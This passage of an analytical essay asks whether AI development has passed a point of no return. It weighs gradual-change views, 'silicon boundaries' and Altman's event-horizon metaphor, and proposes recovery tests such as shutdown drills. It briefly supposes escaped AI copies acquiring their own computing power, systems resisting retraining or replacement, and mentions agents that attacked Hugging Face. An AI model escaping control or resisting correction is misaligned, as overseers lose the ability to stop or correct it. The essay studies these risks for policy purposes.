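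Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, distinguish the invention of a method from the products companies build with it and the changes people make to use those products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. Organisations get most of the benefit only after they rearrange their work, and they also have to deal with regulation. On this view, a sudden advance in the laboratory doesn't produce an equally sudden change in society, so people have time to notice problems and respond.

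The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* applies this to safety by comparing nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands) with resilience (strengthening many separate defences). Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Suppose one chokepoint stops 90 percent of attacks, while four independent defences each stop half. Together the four stop about 94 percent. If one of them fails completely, the other three still stop about 88 percent, but if the chokepoint fails, no attacks are stopped. As with the three stored copies, the advantage shrinks if all the defences share a weakness.

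The same article warns that policymakers who neglect resilience may have to take more burdensome and less effective measures later. So even on this view, delay can make it harder to change course. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. They did not mean "normal" to suggest that adapting to AI will be easy, and they think "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

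*AI is not normal technology*, an online reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, because the later effects could still be very unusual. It still agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice, including the need to keep improving defences.

Slow change can also be hard to reverse. Coal spread through industrial economies over more than a century, and it was harder to give up at the end than at the beginning. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against Kokotajlo's first example, in which a new system becomes unstoppable before anyone outside the laboratory can react. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who also expect gradual change and think the gradualness is part of the danger. The two groups disagree about whether people will still be able to take tasks back from AI as it spreads.

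### Thresholds that move

*Silicon Boundaries* takes a position between these. Thomä and Caldecott think that AI could push societies past irreversible tipping points, but that where those points lie depends on what people do. They define a silicon boundary as a threshold where the benefits of AI and related technologies no longer outweigh their contribution to social instability. Their first version has more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, from trustworthy information to financial stability.

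The idea comes from planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which people risk damaging the systems that support them. In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä explains that physics sets the temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, whereas the amount of AI a society can tolerate depends on its safeguards, its alternatives and how it uses the technology. Regulation, digital education and strong institutions raise that limit, while weak institutions and products designed to exploit people's weaknesses lower it.

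For example, suppose that each year, every unit of AI deployment puts 2 in every thousand workers out of a job, and retraining gets 10 in every thousand back into work. Long-term unemployment starts to rise once deployment passes 5 units. A government that doubles the retraining raises that threshold to 10 units, and one that halves it lowers the threshold to 2.5, even though the technology is the same.

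What computing power is used for matters as well as how much is used. Thomä and Caldecott suggest that a society might want to limit computing power for personal consumption while expanding it for healthcare. A limit on the total would not distinguish between these uses.

Their definition, though, combines the question of whether people would be better off using less of a technology with the question of whether they can cut back. Showing that the technology's costs exceed its benefits settles only the first question. Thomä and Caldecott say that societies may cross a boundary temporarily, and they ask how those that have crossed one can return to safety. So they sometimes use "boundary" to mean a point of no return and sometimes to mean a point where it would be wise to turn back.

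They have not yet set any of the thresholds, and they acknowledge that the science is unsettled. Until they do, the claim is hard to test, because a supporter can say that a society's boundary has moved if it adopts a great deal of AI and stays stable. Good institutions plausibly give a society more room. But some of the listed harms damage those institutions, and a country with weakened courts and press has fewer ways to move its boundaries back out.

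### How would anyone know that a loss was permanent?

A society that has lost control of AI might fail to regain it for decades. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this would not prove the loss permanent, because a claim of permanence needs evidence about why recovery would remain impossible. They also distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will never get it back. People with very little influence may still have a good chance of recovering it.

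Waiting is a slow way to learn whether a loss is permanent. Suppose observers think it equally likely that the loss is permanent or that society has a 10 percent chance of recovering in each decade. If society has not recovered after fifty years, they should raise their estimate that the loss is permanent from 50 percent to about 63 percent. After a century without recovery, it should be about 74 percent. A recovery at any point would show that the loss was not permanent.

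Researchers therefore have to look at the means of recovery while people still have them. The competing views lead to different expectations.

| Question | Evidence that people can still change course | Evidence that they are losing the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Can people do without an AI system? | Planned shutdowns work, and services continue | Shutdowns fail, or each costs more than the last despite preparation |
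| Do AI systems depend on people? | Escaped copies stop when people close accounts and cut off machines | Escaped copies obtain their own computing power and survive attempts to remove them |
| Does opposition have any effect? | Strikes, lawsuits and elections change how organisations use AI | Equally strong opposition changes less as AI does more of the work |
| Can new leaders change the rules? | They can retrain or replace the systems that earlier leaders installed | The systems resist, or nobody else has the access or skill to alter them |

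Evidence in the last column would show that reversal was becoming harder. It would support a claim that the change was permanent only if researchers could also show that the remaining means of reversing it were about to disappear, for example because a government was replacing its last human soldiers and police.

Oil-rich states are a rough comparison for gradual disempowerment, because their governments depend less on taxes from workers. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one, while several Persian Gulf monarchies have used oil money to fund public services without giving citizens much say. Political scientists disagree about how far oil revenue itself weakens democracy, and even a Gulf monarchy needs people to run its army. But Norway's experience suggests that a government can depend less on its citizens' work without becoming less answerable to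 them, at least if strong institutions already exist.

Governments and companies can test the first question in the table now, without waiting for historical evidence. A tax office could run for a week each year without its AI systems while auditors recorded what failed, how long the staff took to adjust and what the exercise cost. If the work became harder every year, the office would learn this while it still employed people who remembered the older methods. It would need to repeat the exercise after each major change to its systems, because coping without one generation of AI is weak evidence that it could cope without the next.

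## What does the comparison with an event horizon claim, and does it hold?

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." By takeoff he meant that AI had begun to help people build better AI, so progress would keep speeding up. An event horizon is the edge of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can come back. If AI development had passed such a point, most proposals for a ban or a slowdown would have come too late.

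### The edge of a black hole

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region where gravity is so strong that anything inside would have to move faster than light to escape. No signal from inside can reach anyone outside, but there is no physical surface at the boundary, according to a reference article from EBSCO. For a black hole that doesn't spin, the horizon's radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and c is the speed of light. This is about 3 kilometres for each solar mass.

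A traveller might not notice crossing an event horizon. If the black hole had the mass of ten Suns, the difference in pull between her head and her feet at the horizon would be about 20 million times Earth's gravity, enough to tear her apart. But this difference shrinks with the square of the mass. At the horizon of a black hole as heavy as ten billion Suns, she would feel nothing unusual, though she would reach the centre within about 43 hours whatever she did with her engines. Distant observers would never see her cross. She would appear to them to freeze at the horizon, as Silver (2026) explains in *A Place at the End of Time*.

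The horizon's position also depends on future events. For example, a spherical shell of light with the mass of ten billion Suns could be closing in on a space station at its centre. The crew wouldn't see it coming, because no warning can travel faster than light. About 55 hours before the shell arrived, the horizon would form at the station and begin to spread outwards. From then on the crew could not escape, although their instruments would give normal readings. But if something scattered the light in time, no horizon would ever have formed there, and the crew would never have been trapped. The crew could not tell which situation they were in from any measurement at the station.

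### How the comparison reached AI

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his friend John von Neumann had talked about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does at zero. In a black hole, the singularity is at the centre, where the equations of gravity break down. The event horizon is a different place, where the equations still work.

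In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the idea to machines more intelligent than people. He wrote that he would be surprised if anyone created greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence could build a still better one in less time, and that people's ways of predicting the future would then stop working. Vinge thought competition would push countries toward this change even if every government feared it, but that people could influence how it began and so make some outcomes more likely.

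In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. One, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects technological change to keep accelerating along a fairly predictable curve. Another follows the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that an intelligent machine could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines. The third is Vinge's, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon school. In its strongest form, it holds that nobody can predict what a much smarter mind will do without being equally smart, so the future after such minds exist is completely unpredictable. Yudkowsky noted that the strong versions of these views conflict. For example, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts, but on the strong event horizon view nobody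 could forecast the merger.

Altman uses the phrase differently. His 2025 essay makes several forecasts, including systems that find new insights in 2026 and robots that work in the physical world in 2027, so he evidently doesn't think the future is unpredictable. He also writes that the least likely part of the work is over. His use of the phrase is most naturally read as a claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is now inevitable, rather than that its development is irreversible.

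In July 2026 Altman told the podcaster Ti Morse, in the episode *Sam Altman* (2026), that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He saw no single moment as the tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* (2026). But he also described the present as one of the "decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another". Nobody inside a black hole has that choice, since every path leads to the centre. Altman may have meant that superintelligence is certain and only who controls it is undecided, since he went on to contrast "AI authoritarianism" with liberty.

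The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026) quotes a more careful version of the comparison, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Business Insider in August. Someone who falls into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever without noticing any change. People may likewise be unable to tell exactly when they enter the singularity. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but said current systems don't keep learning as they work. He compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

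Anyone who compares AI to an event horizon may therefore be making up to four claims: that there is a sharp boundary, that no amount of effort allows a return, that nobody notices the crossing, and that nobody can predict what lies beyond. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are hard to reconcile with others.

### A sharp edge on a smooth curve

Altman's essay gives a reason to doubt that there is a sharp boundary. He writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is "one smooth curve". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) that if the curve looks the same from every point, its appearance is no evidence that today is special.

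Suppose AI's capability doubles every year. At any date, it is eight times what it was three years earlier and an eighth of what it will be three years later. Relative to the current level, the curve would look the same to someone in 2020 as to someone in 2030, and each could conclude that they were living at the turning point.

Some kinds of faster-than-exponential growth do have a special date. Let x be capability, starting at 1. Growth at a rate of 0.1 × x per year is exponential, but if better AI speeds up research so much that the rate is 0.1 × x², capability becomes infinite after ten years.

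| Year | Capability if growth is 0.1 × x | Capability if growth is 0.1 × x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | No finite value |

The last column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, though real developers would run short of chips and electricity first. People could still delay or prevent it. If governments halved the growth factor from 0.1 to 0.05 in year 9, the singularity would come in year 11 instead of year 10. If they slowed research until growth was again proportional to x, the singularity would never come.

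A black hole's event horizon is the same for every traveller, however powerful her rocket. The date after which people can no longer change course on AI, by contrast, depends on who is trying and what means they have, as the reviewers of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out. Some technologies do have sharp thresholds, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, but his threshold stopped only buyers who chose separately, not a government with enough money.

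### Can anyone still turn back?

Several critics say there is no sign that people have lost control of AI. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, accepts that a gentler transformation may be under way, but finds "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control". He also denies that rapid progress means AI has passed a point of no return. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that people can still shut AI off and that it is "mainly because of greed that we don't". This is close to what others call a soft point of no return, in which people could shut AI off but nobody wants to.

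The research director Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and that people would also have to lose control of it. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face neither set their own goals nor sustained themselves, since they were trying to complete a task that people had given them. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that a model's weights don't change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a better model takes another training run, which people have to start.

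That is a good argument against the idea that a model is already rewriting itself, but a weaker one against a runaway process in a whole company. If AI systems designed the next model, wrote its code and planned its training, progress could speed up even though each model's weights stayed fixed. People would still have to approve the training run, but that might become a formality. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that AI is slowly approaching the point where most improvements come from AI working on itself. He isn't alarmed, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age.

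Other critics ask instead how AI compares with the human brain. In *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?*, the AI entrepreneur Lewis Liu compares the roughly 1.8 trillion parameters he attributes to GPT-4 with the 100 to 500 trillion connections in an adult brain, and notes that the brain learns continuously on about 20 watts. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models can do much that it couldn't. But even an up-to-date comparison wouldn't show whether people can give AI up. A technology doesn't have to be intelligent to be hard to give up, and governments took decades to get rid of CFCs.

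The strongest evidence against Altman's statement is his own company's pauses in 2026. They were brief, but they showed that the people in charge of the most advanced work could still stop it more than a year after he said we had passed the event horizon.

The comparison is more accurate for published methods and open weights, but those were already impossible to recall well before June 2025. For "no return at any cost" to be true of AI as a whole, its effects would have to include something like human extinction, or a regime whose AI enforcers nobody could ever overrule.

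### What an unnoticed crossing would mean

Bostrom's claim that people may not notice the crossing is the most plausible part of the comparison. In Arthur's model, the purchase that locks in the market looks like every purchase before it. Motorists in the 1950s could not see that the lead in their exhaust was harming children who lived along the road.

This part of the comparison also gives the least support to an announcement that the point of no return has passed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI has passed it, and she sees people going to work and swimming in lakes. If ordinary life would look like this whether or not the point had passed, her estimate should stay at 30 percent. Altman is right that calm doesn't rule out a crossing, but it isn't evidence for one either.

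A space traveller who knows the black hole's mass and her distance from it can use theory to calculate when she will cross the horizon, provided that nothing else falls in and enlarges it. In principle, a theory could justify a similar claim about AI. Altman's essay describes processes that might drive AI forward: researchers use AI to do faster research, income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build other robots. He calls the present situation a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". These are reasons to expect faster progress. To show that nobody can turn back, he would also need to show that no later law, agreement, accident or change of mind could interrupt the process, so his claim is partly a forecast of decisions that people haven't made yet.

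People may also overlook changes that they could detect. Altman writes that most people are now used to AI after an initial shock. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, disagrees, saying that people are busy, take a few easy benefits and mostly ignore the rest. If he is right, a crossing could go unnoticed because nobody was paying attention, whereas even perfect attention would not help the crew of the space station. A government that regularly practised doing without its AI systems would have a chance to notice in time.

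### Unpredictable and irreversible are different things

Vinge's limit on prediction resembles the singularity at the centre of a black hole more than the horizon around it, because physicists' theory fails only at the centre. They can predict what happens to a traveller just after she crosses the horizon, even though they could never receive her report.

The limit may also be less complete than the strong version suggests. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could reasonably expect it to play well. They could also have unplugged it mid-game. Similarly, people might predict that a superintelligent system would achieve its goals even if they didn't know how it would do so, but this wouldn't reassure them much if they didn't know what the goals were.

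The difficulty of predicting AI's future isn't evidence that people can't reverse AI development. Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable, but the machine was easy to stop. Physicists can calculate how buried nuclear waste will decay over thousands of years, yet nobody can make it harmless today.

In their strong forms, the two claims conflict. If nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, then nobody can know that its inhabitants will be unable to turn back. The weaker claim that people can't rule out a permanent loss avoids this contradiction, and that uncertainty may be a good reason to wait and learn more.

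### Who benefits from saying it is too late?

Liu calls the event horizon an arbitrary, "marketing-driven threshold". He thinks such statements help companies influence policy, attract headlines and present themselves as winners of a race. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter article by a supporter of faster economic growth, also treats Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade, starting with its title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane.

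Riemer and Peter object to similar language about the Hugging Face attack. When people say that an agent "went rogue", they blame the technology and excuse the engineers who failed to contain it. Saying that "the takeoff has started" has the same problem, since it leaves out who started the takeoff and who pays for it to continue. Companies decide each year how many chips to buy and which models to train, and governments decide whether to let them.

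A financial motive doesn't make Altman wrong, and he does leave some decisions open. He calls for society to set broad limits on how people use AI, and for developers to work out how to make AI pursue what people collectively want. But he presents these as ways to manage superintelligence. His opponents most want to decide whether anyone should build it, and he treats that question as settled in his opening sentence.

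The effect of such language on the public is less clear. Talk of a point of no return could frighten people into demanding regulation, or convince them that regulation is useless. Psychologists have tested the effects of metaphors about other subjects, with mixed results. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people the same crime statistics for an imaginary city, but described crime either as a beast preying on it or as a virus infecting it. About three quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read about a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with some changes, including a version without a metaphor, and found no such effect. In a 2017 experiment by Stephen Flusberg and colleagues, Americans who read about a "war" against climate change felt more urgency than those who read about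 a "race" against it.

These experiments didn't concern AI or irreversibility, so they can't show which reaction the event horizon comparison would produce. To find out, researchers could give people the same facts about AI with and without the comparison. They would need to ask separately whether people want regulation and whether they think it can still work, because the comparison might increase support for regulation while reducing confidence that it can work.

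### Ratchets, tipping points, doors and Pandora's box

Writers have other images for changes that are hard to undo, and each implies something different about degree and choice.

| Image | Does going back become harder gradually? | When can people choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Yes, one notch at a time | At every notch, and later if someone can release the catch |
| Tipping point | Only a little at first, then suddenly | Mostly before the threshold, though a larger push may reverse the change |
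| One-way door | No | Just before going through |
| Pandora's box | No | Before opening it |
| Event horizon | No | Before crossing, if anyone knows where it is |

A ratchet is a wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. In 1987 the economic historian Robert Higgs used the image for the growth of American government, which expanded in wars and other crises and never fully shrank back. The image also suits the spread of AI through offices and public services, where each new use makes withdrawal a little harder. A ratchet's catch is a separate part from its wheel, and what prevents withdrawal can likewise be separate from the technology. If a ten-year contract keeps a ministry from dropping its AI supplier, the ministry can negotiate a shorter contract next time without any change in the technology.

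A tipping point is a better comparison for processes that reinforce themselves, such as the loss of skills in Park and colleagues' model. It draws attention to small changes near the threshold, but it can make the result look like an accident of nature, even where schools or governments could move the threshold.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, popularized the image of one-way doors in business. In a letter to shareholders published in 2016, he advised making irreversible decisions slowly and reversible ones quickly, and warned that large companies often treat reversible decisions as if they were irreversible. Of these images, only this one focuses on the decision. It fits Altman's postponement of OpenAI's open model in 2025, since the company could delay publication as often as it liked but could publish the model only once. The image works badly where no single decision matters much,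 as when millions of people each hand over a little more of their work.

The story of Pandora's box comes from the Greek poet Hesiod. Pandora lifts the lid of a jar, and miseries escape to wander among people forever, leaving only hope inside. The image fits open weights, except that companies release models one at a time. Moonshot AI can't recall Kimi K2, but it can still choose not to release the weights of its next model.
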